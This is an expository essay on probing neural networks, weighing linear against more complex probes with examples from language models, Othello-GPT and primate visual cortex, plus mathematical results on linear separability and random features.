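Hewitt and Liang asked whether a successful probe shows that the representation encodes linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues replied that this is a false choice and that researchers should use the best-performing probe they can find, however complex.

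Their argument relies on the fact that a probe gives only a lower bound on the mutual information. The probe with the most accurate probabilities gives the tightest bound, so restricting the choice of probe can only loosen the bound. A probe that has learned the task and predicts well on new sentences must be getting the necessary information from the representation, so on this view learning the task is no different from finding the information.

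Pimentel and colleagues also criticised the control tasks. In real English, "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The ideal probe for such a task is a lookup table, so a researcher who maximises selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising. They saw no reason to penalise memorisation, since anyone who knows a language has memorised many words.

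The two groups drew opposite lessons from the same mistakes. Hewitt and Liang found that their MLP often labelled singular proper nouns ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company's name, as plural. They suspected that the MLP was combining separate signs that a word is plural and that it is a name, which a linear probe is less able to do. Pimentel and colleagues answered that such mistakes are a reason to use a better probe. The MLP was slightly more accurate overall, so they expected simpler probes to mislead researchers more often.

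Each side is right about a different quantity. Pimentel and colleagues want to estimate mutual information, so any limit on the probe is a source of error. Hewitt and Liang want to know how easily a property can be read from a representation, so the limit on the probe is part of the measurement. When a linear probe gives 0 bits for the exclusive-or of two fair bits, that is a bad estimate of the mutual information, which is 1 bit, but an exact measure of the information linear probes can use.

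Explicitness depends on the form in which a representation holds information. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe would provide insight into language but none into the representations. They acknowledge, however, that simple probes may reveal whether information is in a form that later users can exploit.

Their advice is sound for claims that information is absent, such as the claim that a set of features hides people's gender, because an adversary is not limited to weighted sums.

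Pimentel and colleagues proposed replacing control tasks with control functions, which reduce a representation to something simpler, such as the identity of the word. Researchers then measure how much information about the target this reduction removes. Belinkov reports that Zhu and Rudzicz later showed the two kinds of control to be almost equivalent, both in theory and in experiments. So the groups disagreed more about what the result of the comparison means than about which comparison to run.

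### Accuracy against complexity

*Pareto Probing* proposes that researchers report results for a range of probes instead of choosing one. It argues that aiming only for accuracy or only for simplicity leads to absurd results. The most accurate probe reveals only what the sentence contains. The simplest probes can use little more than a word's identity, so they do best on a code that only identifies words, and judging by them alone would imply that such a code encodes more grammar than BERT.

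A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. Plotting the accuracy of the optimal probes against their complexity gives a curve for each representation. The area under this curve, called the Pareto hypervolume, summarises it in one number.

On part-of-speech labelling in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, linear probes were more accurate with word vectors that ignore context than with BERT at every level of complexity, as measured by the size of the probe's weights. The researchers concluded that the task was too easy, because the word alone largely determines the label. They then asked probes to recover the full dependency tree of each sentence, which requires context. In English, BERT had a hypervolume of 0.57, while fastText had 0.40. BERT also scored higher in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but in Marathi it scored 0.25 to fastText's 0.27.

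The curves still depend on how one measures a probe's complexity. The study measured it by the rank of a linear probe's weight matrix (roughly, how many independent weighted sums the probe uses), by the size of the weights, and by how well a probe can memorise shuffled labels. These measures can disagree. Multiplying all of a layer's activations by ten would let a linear probe make the same predictions with weights a tenth as large. The layer would then look easier to read when judged by weight size, but not when judged by rank. The study warns that the choice of measure affects how much linguistic structure a researcher will find.

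### Matching the probe to the question and to the network

Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that the right expressivity depends on why one is probing. They list five goals:

| Goal | Suitable probe |
|---|---|
| Find out whether a property is predictable at all | A decoder with no limit on complexity |
| Compare two descriptions of what drives the activations | Preferably an encoder, which predicts the activations from the properties |
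| Find activity to alter in a causal experiment | An encoder or a decoder, with no fixed limit |
| Find out whether later stages could use the information | A decoder that imitates those stages |
| Discover how the representation is organised | A probe whose mathematical form is the hypothesis about the organisation |

This list settles much of the dispute between Hewitt and Liang and their critics, since an unlimited decoder suits the first goal and a limited one suits the fourth. Readers therefore need to know the purpose of a probe to interpret its result. Most claims that a layer explicitly represents something belong with the fourth goal, because they are about what can easily use the information.

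Ivanova and colleagues note that many neuroscientists use linear decoders to estimate what information the next brain region can use, on the assumption that it reads its input linearly. They consider this a reasonable approximation in many cases, but neurons also perform nonlinear computations in their dendrites, the branches that receive signals. Most steps from one layer of a language model to the next are nonlinear too. A linear probe may therefore understate what the next stage can use.

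*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea of imitating later stages into a rule that a probe should have exactly the same form as the component whose abilities it is meant to assess. The last component of a language model takes weighted sums and converts them to probabilities, so its probe should be linear. Probes for other components should usually be nonlinear.

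They applied the rule to attention heads, the only components of a transformer that combine information from several words. For words $i$ and $j$ with vectors $r_i$ and $r_j$, a head computes the score

$$\alpha_{ij} = (K r_i) \cdot (Q r_j)$$

where $K$ and $Q$ are matrices of weights. It then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The researchers built a probe of this form and trained new values of $K$ and $Q$, so that large weights would link words that are connected in the sentence's syntax tree. They multiplied the weights along a tree's links and normalised the result to get the tree's probability.

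They estimated that an English sentence carries 31.2 bits of information about its syntax tree on average. The probe extracted 28.0 bits, or 90%, from the best layer of BERT. It got 27.7 bits from ALBERT and 25.5 from RoBERTa, two related models, but far less from an untrained network with BERT's architecture. When the researchers forced $K$ and $Q$ to be equal, as in earlier syntax probes, the best result fell to about 23 bits. Previous work may therefore have underestimated what attention heads can extract.

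This rule is the least arbitrary of the three, because the network's design supplies the family of predictors. We still have to choose the size of the component (a single attention head, a whole layer or, as in Choi and colleagues' speech experiments, everything up to the output) and whether to keep its actual weights. The attention probe learned its own $K$ and $Q$, so it showed that a head of that design could extract syntax with suitable weights. None of BERT's existing heads produced attention weights that closely resembled syntax trees, but it remains open whether the heads together use syntax in some distributed way.

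### Coding the target

Even with a fixed probe, the result can depend on how the experimenter writes down the answer. Suppose a layer encodes a direction $\theta$ as two activations, $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, the coordinates of a point on a circle. All directions are equally likely, and the experimenter measures them in radians from $-\pi$ to $\pi$. Can a linear probe recover the direction?

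If the target is $\theta$ itself, the probe must approximate it by a weighted sum $a\cos\theta + b\sin\theta + c$. The average of $\theta$ is 0, and its covariance with $\cos\theta$ is also 0, because the positive and negative angles cancel. Only the sine helps:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\theta,\sin\theta)=\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\theta\sin\theta\,d\theta = 1, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\sin\theta)=\frac12$$

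The best weight is the covariance divided by the variance, so the best linear prediction is $2\sin\theta$. This prediction has a variance of 2, while $\theta$ has a variance of $\pi^2/3$. The share of variance explained is therefore

$$R^2 = \frac{2}{\pi^2/3} = \frac{6}{\pi^2} \approx 0.61.$$

If the experimenter instead trains a linear probe to predict $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, it recovers both perfectly, since each is already an activation. Together they determine the direction completely. The same probe family on the same layer therefore suggests that the layer represents direction perfectly under this coding but only partially under the other.

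The errors under the first coding come from where the experimenter cuts the circle. Directions of 179° and −179° are two degrees apart and produce almost identical activations, but their labels are at opposite ends of the scale. The linear probe predicts a value near 0 for both and is wrong by nearly 180°. If the experimenter measured angles from 0° to 360° instead, the layer would be the same and $R^2$ would still be 0.61, but the worst errors would occur near 0°.

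Suppose another layer has a single activation equal to $\theta$. Now a linear probe recovers $\theta$ perfectly, explains 61% of the variance in $\sin\theta$ and explains none of the variance in $\cos\theta$:

| Activations | Target $\theta$ | Target $\cos\theta$ | Target $\sin\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$ | 0.61 | 1 | 1 |
| $\theta$ | 1 | 0 | 0.61 |

Each layer's activations determine the other's, so both layers have the same information about the direction. Which layer is more convenient depends on what the network computes next. A later neuron that should respond most strongly near a preferred direction $\varphi$ can get a suitable signal from the first layer with one weighted sum, because $\cos\theta\cos\varphi + \sin\theta\sin\varphi$ equals $\cos(\theta-\varphi)$, which is highest when $\theta$ matches $\varphi$.

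### Black and white, mine and yours

The best-known case of this kind comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the player then flips the trapped discs to their own colour. The list of moves determines the whole board, but working it out requires keeping track of all the flips.

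In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random Othello games. Its only input was lists of moves, and it learned to predict legal next moves with an error rate of 0.01%. The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had at least 20% error at every layer, while an MLP probe reached 1.7%. The researchers concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

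This left open the possibility that the MLP was computing the board itself, a concern that *Agentic Large Language Models* also raises. A result in the original study is evidence against this. The same kind of MLP had an error rate of at least 25% on an untrained copy of the network, so it could not work out the board from just any encoding of the moves.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels. They classified each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). A linear probe now classified 99.6% of squares correctly. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, later repeated the comparison on the same trained network. The table gives the error rate at the best layer in each study:

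| Coding and probe | Li, Hopkins and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues | Garg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty; linear | 20.4% | 25.0% | 25.5% |
| Black, white or empty; MLP | 1.7% | 1.3% | 10.8% |
| Mine, yours or empty; linear | not tested | 0.4% | 1.4% |

The difference between the two codings is an exclusive-or. A disc is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) explains that the labels for the same disc therefore alternate from one move to the next. Even if a layer encodes both the owner of each disc and whose turn it is, a linear probe cannot combine them to get the colour. It can still recognise empty squares, which make up a little under half of the board. A probe that identified all the empty squares and guessed the colour of each disc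 would be right about 73% of the time, close to what the linear probes achieved.

An MLP needs only a few hidden units to combine owner and turn. The MLP in the original study probably did little more than that, while the network did the harder computation of tracking the flips. Li, Hopkins and colleagues were right that the board can be recovered from the network's activations and that black and white are not linearly decodable, but their conclusion that the board lacks a simple linear form held only for their labels.

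The new coding also suits the network's task, because the rules for legal moves depend only on which discs are the player's own and which are the opponent's, as *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out. The paper found that linear probes for this coding succeed even in an Othello network with a single layer. In the eight-layer network, Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attend only to one player's moves, alternating between odd and even moves as the turn changes. They also edited the network's representation of the board by adding their probes' directions to the activations. The network's predictions then contained an average of 0.10 errors relative to the legal moves on the edited board, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Edits based on the MLP probes left 0.12 errors, so success at editing did not favour either description of the board.

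The amount of training data also affects how large the gap between codings looks. Garg trained his probes on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than the earlier studies had used. This greatly reduced the accuracy of the MLP probe for black and white, but the linear probe for mine and yours was still 98.6% accurate.

He also tested how well the board could be predicted without tracking any flips. A decoder given who had placed each disc and how long ago classified squares as black, white or empty with 80% accuracy, compared with 74.5% for the linear probe on the network's activations. The linear probe's score under this original coding is therefore not evidence that the network tracks flips. When discs were coded as mine and yours instead, the decoder without flips reached 81%, and the linear probe closed 92% of the gap between 81% and perfect accuracy.

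### Moving the work into the labels

Changing what a probe predicts can have the same effect as enlarging the probe. For example, an MLP probe on Othello-GPT can predict whether a disc is black or white by combining whose disc it is with whose turn it is. Alternatively, a linear probe can decode whether the disc belongs to the player to move, and the experimenter, who knows whose turn it is, can then work out the colour. The computation is the same in both cases, but in the second the experimenter does part of it, so that part isn't counted in the probe's complexity.

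If we could choose the labels freely, linear decodability would mean nothing, because a linear probe can perfectly decode any weighted sum of activations. A coding therefore needs some justification other than the probe's success. In Othello, the rules of the game provide one. Nanda and colleagues describe a harder case, a model of the physical world with a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or, since gravity depends on the squared distance, we could equally call it a linear representation of the quantity the model needs. They conclude that what counts as a natural feature may depend on the observer.

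The same difficulty applies to variables that might be evidence of metacognition. A researcher who probes a language model for its confidence can use the probability $p$ that its answer is correct, or the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Unlike in a game, there are no rules that determine which of the two is the model's confidence. Going from 50% to 90% adds 2.2 to the log-odds, and going from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3, although the second step changes the probability by less than one percentage point. If an activation rises in proportion to the log-odds, a linear probe will recover the log-odds exactly but the probability only approximately.

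## The case for linear decodability as the standard

Neuroscientists also have to choose a probe, and most choose a linear one. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, give the usual reason. If a linear decoder can recover a variable from a brain area, then a downstream neuron that receives input from enough of the area could read the variable directly. Researchers sometimes call information "explicit" when downstream neurons could read it this way.

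Other researchers turn the test into a definition. Kriegeskorte and Kievit, quoted in *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017), hold that neurons explicitly represent a property if a linear combination of their activities is enough to read it out.

The two definitions can give different results, because some neurons may do more than add up their inputs. Kriegeskorte and Douglas mention radial basis functions, which respond most strongly when the input is close to a preferred pattern. Suppose an activation can be 0, 1 or 2, and the target is true only when the activation is 1. No weight and threshold can separate 1 from both 0 and 2, so the target is not linearly decodable, but a neuron tuned to 1 could read out the target directly in one step.

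If "explicit" just meant "linearly decodable", a linear probe would detect explicit information by definition, but its success would not show what the rest of the system can do with that information. Defending the linear standard therefore requires arguments that connect the probe's success to something outside the probe.

### Untangling

The visual system is the standard example of a system that makes information linearly decodable. In *Untangling invariant object recognition*, DiCarlo and Cox (2007) describe it as untangling the curved surfaces that different objects form in retinal activity. Each surface covers all possible views of one object and is called that object's manifold.

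Movement can make two objects impossible for a linear decoder to separate, even on a ring of just four light-sensitive cells. Suppose a bar lights two neighbouring cells and a pair of dots lights two opposite cells. The bar has four possible positions and the dots have two. Averaged over its positions, each object lights every cell half of the time. A linear decoder's average score is therefore the same for both objects, whatever its weights, so no threshold can put all the bars on one side and all the dots on the other.

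Now suppose the next layer has one neuron for each of the six pairs of cells. Each neuron adds the values of its two cells, subtracts 1 and replaces a negative result with zero, so each image activates exactly one neuron. The outputs of the four neurons for neighbouring pairs add up to 1 for a bar and 0 for dots, wherever the object is. The layer has untangled the objects and kept their positions, which a linear decoder can recover with different weights.

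A single neuron that was active for every bar and silent for every dot would separate the objects equally well, but it would lose their positions. DiCarlo and Cox use this contrast to criticise the textbook picture of the inferior temporal cortex (IT), in which each neuron responds to its preferred object regardless of position, size or viewing angle. A population of such neurons would collapse each manifold to a point. DiCarlo and Cox argue that IT instead flattens the manifolds, so that a linear decoder can read out the object or its pose from the same neurons. Later recordings from macaques fit this view, as position, size and pose, as well as object category, were easier to decode linearly from IT than from earlier areas.

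DiCarlo and Cox illustrate their proposal with manifolds from 500 simulated neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical stage of vision, and 500 in IT. They gave the simulated IT neurons suitable responses and acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to compute such responses from real images, so the pictures are not evidence that the real IT works this way. The evidence came from recordings of about 200 neurons in IT. Within 300 milliseconds of an image appearing, linear classifiers could accurately identify the object's category from these neurons' firing rates, even though the object's position and size varied. Nonlinear classifiers did not do substantially better. The linear classifiers failed on a simulated V1 population of equal size, so the classifiers alone could not explain the success with IT.

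In *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex*, Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar (2026) measured how much this format changes when an animal learns new objects. They trained three macaques to match each image to one of eight objects, such as an elephant or a chair, using 800 images with randomly generated views and backgrounds. The monkeys' d′, a measure of discrimination that is 0 for guessing, rose from 0.50 to 2.82.

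The researchers then recorded from electrodes in IT while the trained monkeys and three untrained ones passively watched images for a tenth of a second each. They drew 159 recording sites from each group, with equal numbers from each monkey, and trained linear classifiers to identify the object. On held-out images, the classifiers scored 3.31 with activity from the trained monkeys and 2.70 with activity from the untrained ones. Training made the objects easier to separate, but most of the linear format was also present in the untrained monkeys.

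### One step from use

The most common argument for the linear standard is about readout:

1. If the next stage can read a variable in a single step, the representation makes that variable explicit.
2. In a single step, a neuron can compute a weighted sum of its inputs and compare it with a threshold.
3. A linear decoder does the same with the same activity.
4. Therefore, if a linear decoder recovers a variable, the representation makes it explicit.

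The argument requires only that neurons can compute thresholded sums, which DiCarlo and Cox regard as a single, biologically plausible step. The conclusion still holds if neurons can do more, but the argument then gives no reason to deny that a variable is explicit when a linear decoder cannot recover it, as with the neuron tuned to 1.

The first premise is about what the next stage *can* read, whether or not it has learned to. Monkeys that knew how Sörensen and colleagues' task worked but had not yet learned the objects scored 0.50, while a linear decoder scored 2.70 with IT activity from untrained monkeys. The two scores come from different animals, but the large gap suggests that the information was available to a linear readout before the monkeys had learned to use it. Sörensen and colleagues note that a new linear readout from IT could in principle explain how animals learn new objects,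 although they found that IT itself changed too.

Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond linear regression*, doubt that linear decoders model the brain's readout well. Some studies decode from the whole brain at once, using electrodes or sensors outside the head, but no brain region could read such a signal. Even within one area, real readout is probably partly nonlinear and sparse (a neuron uses only some of the area's cells), whereas a linear decoder usually assigns a weight to every measured cell. Ivanova and colleagues conclude that a linear decoder can miss information that a nonlinear neuron could extract, and can also combine signals in ways that no neuron does.

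Sparseness may not matter much in IT. *The inferior temporal cortex is a potential cortical precursor of orthographic processing* studied monkeys that had not been trained on its tasks and found that sparse readouts from IT were sufficient for many visual discriminations, including some with strings of letters. The objection is also weaker for language models. In the fully connected part of a transformer layer, every neuron receives the whole activation vector, so a probe with a weight for each activation has the same inputs as those neurons.

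The worry about nonlinearity is harder to answer, because it is unclear why the next stage should be one neuron. A layer of neurons followed by another weighted sum is also a natural unit, and if the layer is wide enough, the unit can approximate practically any function. If "the next stage" means such a unit with no limit on its width, it could read every recoverable variable, including the identity of an object from raw pixels, and all of these variables would count as explicit under the readout argument.

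One can reply that real layers have limited width and that the amount of computation matters. Computing the exclusive-or of two bits takes one extra neuron and a weighted sum, while the visual system uses several cortical areas to identify an object from the retina's activity. This is a good reason to consider the exclusive-or more explicit in the two bits than the object's identity is in the retina's activity. But it also makes a single weighted sum only the lowest level on a scale of difficulty, and the argument gives no reason to draw a sharp line just above that level.

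Ivanova and colleagues recommend replacing the choice between linear and nonlinear decoders with a scale of complexity, based on a measure such as the number of adjustable parameters, the length of the decoder's description or the number of examples it needs. They consider later stages more likely to use a variable if a simpler decoder can extract it. A linear decoder that reads five neurons is much simpler than a linear decoder that reads 500. If both started with 500 available inputs, counting the parameters before training would miss this difference, but description length could capture it.

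### What a linear probe cannot do

Another argument for linear probes is that, unlike more powerful ones, they are too weak to do most of the computation themselves, so when a linear decoder recovers something as complex as an object's identity, the representation must already have been in a suitable form. Ritchie and colleagues find this reasoning in several brain-imaging papers. In one of them, Naselaris and colleagues warn that a sufficiently powerful nonlinear classifier could decode almost any feature from the information implicit in a brain area.

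The argument does not show that the network created the suitable form, because the variable may have been easy to decode from the input. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a linear probe decoded computational effort perfectly after the first layer, perhaps because the instructions used different words. Only a comparison with the input, or with an untrained network, can show what the later layers contributed.

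Linear decoders are also more flexible than they seem. Kriegeskorte and Douglas imagine a decoder that learns to distinguish one photograph of a cat from one photograph of a dog. Tested on new recordings of responses to the same photographs, it should succeed in the retina as well as in IT, because the two images produce different activity in both. Adding more photographs doesn't solve the problem if the test reuses them, because a linear decoder has enough weights to separate many particular images. Researchers have to test it on cats and dogs that were not in the training set.

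Even when a decoder performs well on new images, it may be relying on simpler features that correlate with the variable. *Contributions of early and mid-level visual cortex to high-level object categorization* reports that linear methods could decode from V1 and V4, an intermediate area, whether a picture showed an animal and how large the object was in real life. If any accuracy above chance were enough to make a representation explicit, V1 would explicitly represent animals, which conflicts with the idea that later areas make object categories explicit.

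Kriegeskorte and Douglas explain that accuracy above chance shows that the activity contains some linearly decodable information, but not that a plane separates the categories. To claim separability, a researcher would have to attribute the remaining errors to noisy or incomplete measurements. Reporting the accuracy is therefore more informative than reporting only whether the categories are decodable, and comparing two areas is more informative still. When the same kind of classifier succeeds with 200 neurons from IT and fails with 200 from a simulated V1, the difference must come from the populations. Part of that difference could still be in the information they contain rather than its format, because V1 neurons respond only to small parts of an image and 200 of them may leave much of it uncovered.

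The argument from weakness supports using a limited probe, but not specifically a linear one. A linear probe that can read only ten neurons is more limited than an ordinary linear probe. Hewitt and Liang used control tasks to show that ordinary linear probes memorise a good deal, and that limiting their rank reduces this.

### Pressure from the output

For some variables, one can prove that a network must make them linearly decodable. An image classifier usually ends by computing one score for each category $k$ from its last hidden layer $h$:

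$$s_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$$

It then chooses the category with the highest score. It prefers category $k$ to category $j$ exactly when

$$(w_k - w_j)\cdot h + (b_k - b_j) > 0,$$

which means that $h$ is on one side of a flat boundary. The network can choose the right category for every image only if such boundaries separate the categories in its last hidden layer. If it is right for 90% of new photographs, then there is a linear decoder that is 90% accurate on that layer, namely the network's own final step. Training the network to classify images therefore pushes it to untangle the categories, which helps to explain why Alain and Bengio's linear probes did best near the output.

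This is the most rigorous of the arguments because it requires no assumptions about how the next stage reads the layer. The final weighted sums are part of the network's design.

The same algebra applies to language models. A model turns its scores into probabilities in such a way that the log-odds between two possible next tokens equal the difference between their scores:

$$\ln\frac{p_k}{p_j} = s_k - s_j$$

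Suppose a researcher asks a model a yes-or-no question and defines its confidence as the log-odds of "yes" against "no". A linear probe can recover this quantity exactly from the vector that the model uses to compute its scores. The same is true of any model with this kind of output, even an untrained one, so the probe's success would not be evidence that the model monitors its own reliability.

The argument's weakness is that it applies only to what the network outputs. The algebra does not require an image classifier to make an object's position or pose linearly decodable. A last layer that collapsed each category to a single point would classify images just as well as one that kept this information. Researchers need probes for variables such as whether a language model is being tested or how expert its reader is, but no one trains the model to output these.

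Networks often make variables other than their outputs linearly decodable. Othello-GPT was trained only to predict moves, yet a linear probe could recover which discs belonged to the player to move. Networks trained to categorise objects also represent position and size in a more linearly decodable form in later layers, as the macaque's visual system does. Sörensen and colleagues used such networks to predict that learning to discriminate objects would also change how IT responds to properties the monkeys had not been trained on. These are findings about particular systems, and training a network to produce the right output does not guarantee that other variables will become linearly decodable.

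The argument extends to hidden layers only if we also assume that a single neuron signals the variable. If that neuron thresholds a weighted sum of the previous layer's activity, and is active exactly when the variable is true, then the variable must be linearly separable in the previous layer. The argument doesn't guarantee this for a variable that no single neuron signals.

### The decoder's dictum

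Ritchie and colleagues attack the step from successful decoding to representation. What they call the "decoder's dictum" is the principle that if researchers can decode information from patterns of neural activity, they have strong evidence about what those patterns represent. They reconstruct the reasoning behind it as follows:

1. If a decoder can distinguish two conditions from neural activity, the activity contains information about them.
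2. If neural activity represents something, there must be a way to decode it.
3. A representation carries information in a format that the system can use.
4. A linear decoder is a reasonable approximation of how the brain decodes its own signals.
5. Therefore, successful linear decoding is good evidence that the activity represents the decoded information.

Ritchie and colleagues accept, at least for the sake of argument, that linear decoders are biologically plausible, but they deny that this makes linear decoding a conservative method. A linear decoder can use any weighted combination of signals that distinguishes the conditions, and that combination may have nothing to do with the signals the brain uses.

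Their main example is the orientation of lines. Neurons in V1 are arranged in columns according to the orientation they prefer, and neuroscientists understand this code fairly well. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen, divides the brain into volumes called voxels. A typical voxel is more than 2 millimetres wide, and the column pattern in humans repeats about every 2 millimetres. The voxels should therefore be too coarse to show the pattern, yet linear decoders can recover orientation from them.

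There are several competing explanations for how a decoder can read orientation from V1 voxels. Each voxel might happen to contain slightly more columns of one orientation than another. The decoder might instead use a large-scale bias in how V1 maps the visual field, or activity caused by the edges of the stimulus. The decoder's success correctly indicates that V1 represents orientation, but it may depend on irregularities in the measurements that no neuron uses.

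Using decoding accuracy to identify the brain area that best represents motion would give the wrong answer. Most neurons in V5/MT+, an area specialised for motion, respond to its direction, compared with fewer than half of those in V1. Yet in an fMRI study by Seymour and colleagues, a classifier was 86% accurate with activity from V1 and only 65% with activity from V5/MT+. A later study found a bias in responses to different directions in V1 but not in V5/MT+, which may explain the result.

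A failure to decode information from a brain area is also unreliable evidence that the information is absent. In macaques, researchers using fMRI could not decode the identity of faces from certain areas, even though recordings from single neurons show that those areas strongly represent identity.

Ritchie and colleagues also consider whether connecting decoding with behaviour helps. In one shape-recognition experiment, the category could be decoded from the lateral occipital cortex when people answered correctly but not when they made mistakes. In earlier visual areas, decoding did not depend on whether the answer was correct. This suggests that only the information in the lateral occipital cortex guided the answers. Ritchie and colleagues accept such results as evidence but consider them insufficient, because badly formatted information in one area can be correlated with the information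 that another area uses.

They have more confidence in studies that use the arrangement of activity patterns to predict behaviour through a psychological model. For example, people tend to categorise an object faster when its activity pattern lies further from a linear classifier's boundary between two categories. A standard model of decision-making predicts this if people's judgements depend on a similar boundary.

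Ritchie and colleagues conclude that decoding cannot show that information is used, or even that it is usable. Their examples establish the point about usability for fMRI, but not for every kind of recording. The readout argument assumes that the decoder and the next neuron have access to the same activity, but an fMRI decoder uses blood oxygen levels averaged over each voxel, which no neuron receives. A probe on Qwen3-14B reads the same numbers that the model passes to its next layer. If a linear probe recovers a variable from them on new examples, a neuron in that layer with the right weights could compute the same weighted sum. Recordings from individual neurons are an intermediate case, because the recorded neurons may not all send signals to the same place.

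So a claim about format alone can hold despite the objection to the dictum, if the decoder reads what the next stage receives. Claiming that the next stage also has the right weights requires further evidence. Pohl and colleagues (2026) call a neural response "functional" if it makes information about a feature available for integration with other cognitive processes, such as those that turn the information into a movement. Decoding from a single area cannot show that a response is functional in this sense, because the decoder takes the place of those other processes.

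It can also be unclear which variable a successful decoder has found. In *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, Gessell, Geib and De Brigard imagine a neuroscientist who trains a classifier to distinguish brain activity for living and non-living things. A colleague later finds the images and recordings without their labels, notices that the images show either small or large things, and trains a classifier on that distinction. By coincidence, all the small things were living and all the large ones were not. The second classifier therefore sorts the brain patterns exactly as the first did, which leaves it unclear whether the patterns represent life or size.

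Gessell and colleagues agree that in practice one would run another experiment with large living things and small non-living ones, but they argue that some other category could always coincide with the new labels. This is a serious problem for a claim about what the patterns represent. A claim about format can be more modest, because life and size may both be linearly decodable. In the original set of images, if one is, the other must be too. But the claim then holds only for images like those in the set, just as a claim about audience expertise in Qwen3-14B holds only for prompts worded like Li and colleagues' prompts.

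## Where the linear standard admits too much and too little

A linear probe with far more weights than training examples can usually fit even random labels. Counting the ways a flat boundary can split a set of points shows that the probe can still usually do this when there are somewhat more examples than activations it reads.

### Counting the ways to split a set of points

The information theorist Thomas Cover published the exact count in 1965. Take $N$ points in $d$ dimensions in general position, which means that no flat boundary passes through more than $d$ of them. There are $2^N$ ways to label the points with two classes, and a flat boundary can separate the classes in

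$$C(N,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

of them. The proof adds the points one at a time. Every separable labelling of the old points extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways if some separating boundary passes through the new point, since a slight shift then puts the point on either side. Counting the labellings that extend in both ways turns out to be the same problem in one dimension fewer, so $C(N+1,d) = C(N,d) + C(N,d-1)$, and the formula follows.

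For the four corners of a square, the formula gives 14 of the 16 labellings. The two exceptions are the exclusive-or and its opposite.

Dividing by $2^N$ gives the share of labellings that are separable, which equals the probability of getting at most $d$ heads in $N-1$ tosses of a fair coin. Many networks produce vectors of 768 numbers. For 1,000 such vectors, the share is the probability of at most 768 heads in 999 tosses, where the expected number of heads is about 500 and the standard deviation is about 16.

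| Points in 768 dimensions | Labellings that a flat boundary can separate |
|---|---|
| 769 or fewer | All |
| 1,000 | All but fewer than one in $10^{60}$ |
| 1,538 | Exactly half |
| 2,000 | Fewer than one in $10^{24}$ |

Testing a probe on new examples guards against such fits, but success shows only that the target depends on the activations in some regular way. A probe can also generalise when trained on the activations of an untrained network, so its success does not show that training arranged the activations to suit the target.

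### Why random features can be enough

Kutluozen and colleagues base their criticism of linear probes on a classical result about random features. Imagine an endless supply of simple functions of the input $x$, such as cosines of randomly weighted sums. Write one of them as $\psi_\omega(x)$, where $\omega$ stands for its random weights. Many targets $z(x)$ are weighted averages over the whole supply:

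$$z(x) = \mathbb{E}_\omega[\beta(\omega)\,\psi_\omega(x)]$$

An untrained layer with $d$ neurons contains $d$ random draws from the supply. Averaging over these draws estimates the full average, much as a poll estimates the opinion of a population:

$$\hat z(x) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\beta(\omega_i)\,\psi_{\omega_i}(x)$$

This estimate is a weighted sum of activations, so a linear probe can compute it. If no feature exceeds $K$ in size and the root-mean-square of the weights $\beta$ is at most $R$, the expected squared error is at most $K^2R^2/d$. A wide enough random layer therefore makes the target linearly decodable to any desired accuracy, including on new inputs.

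The required width of the layer depends on $R$, which is larger for targets that vary with the input in more complicated ways. The argument is therefore weak for a target like object identity in photographs, which might require an impossibly wide random layer. For simpler targets, only an experiment can show whether ordinary widths are enough.

### An untrained network that passes the test

Kutluozen and colleagues ran such an experiment with two numbers drawn at random from a square. They fed the numbers through 256 fixed random cosines and then through a small network whose width they varied from 4 to 1,024. They trained some of the networks so that a weighted sum of the final features would give each number, and left others with their random initial weights.

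Forward $R^2$ is the share of the variance in the two numbers that a linear probe explains. In the untrained networks, it rose to nearly 1 at a width of about 100. At that width and above, forward decoding could not distinguish a trained network from an untrained one.

To tell them apart, the researchers measured how much of the representation the two numbers account for. Reverse predictivity uses a linear map in the opposite direction, from the factors $z$ that generated the data to the features $f$:

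$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|f - (Wz+\mu)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|f - \mathbb{E}f\|^2}$$

Kutluozen and colleagues call a network a linear world model of some factors if the factors linearly explain most of the variance of its features, as measured by reverse $R^2$. Suppose a layer has 768 uncorrelated activations of equal variance and 12 of them are the factors. Forward $R^2$ is 1 because a probe can read those 12, but reverse $R^2$ is 12/768, or 1.6%.

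They also trained a probe on points near the centre of the square and tested it on points further out. The results at a width of 1,024 were:

| Network | Forward $R^2$ | Reverse $R^2$ | $R^2$ outside the training region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, with a penalty on large weights | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Trained, without the penalty | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Untrained | 1.00 | about 0.2 | 0.89 |

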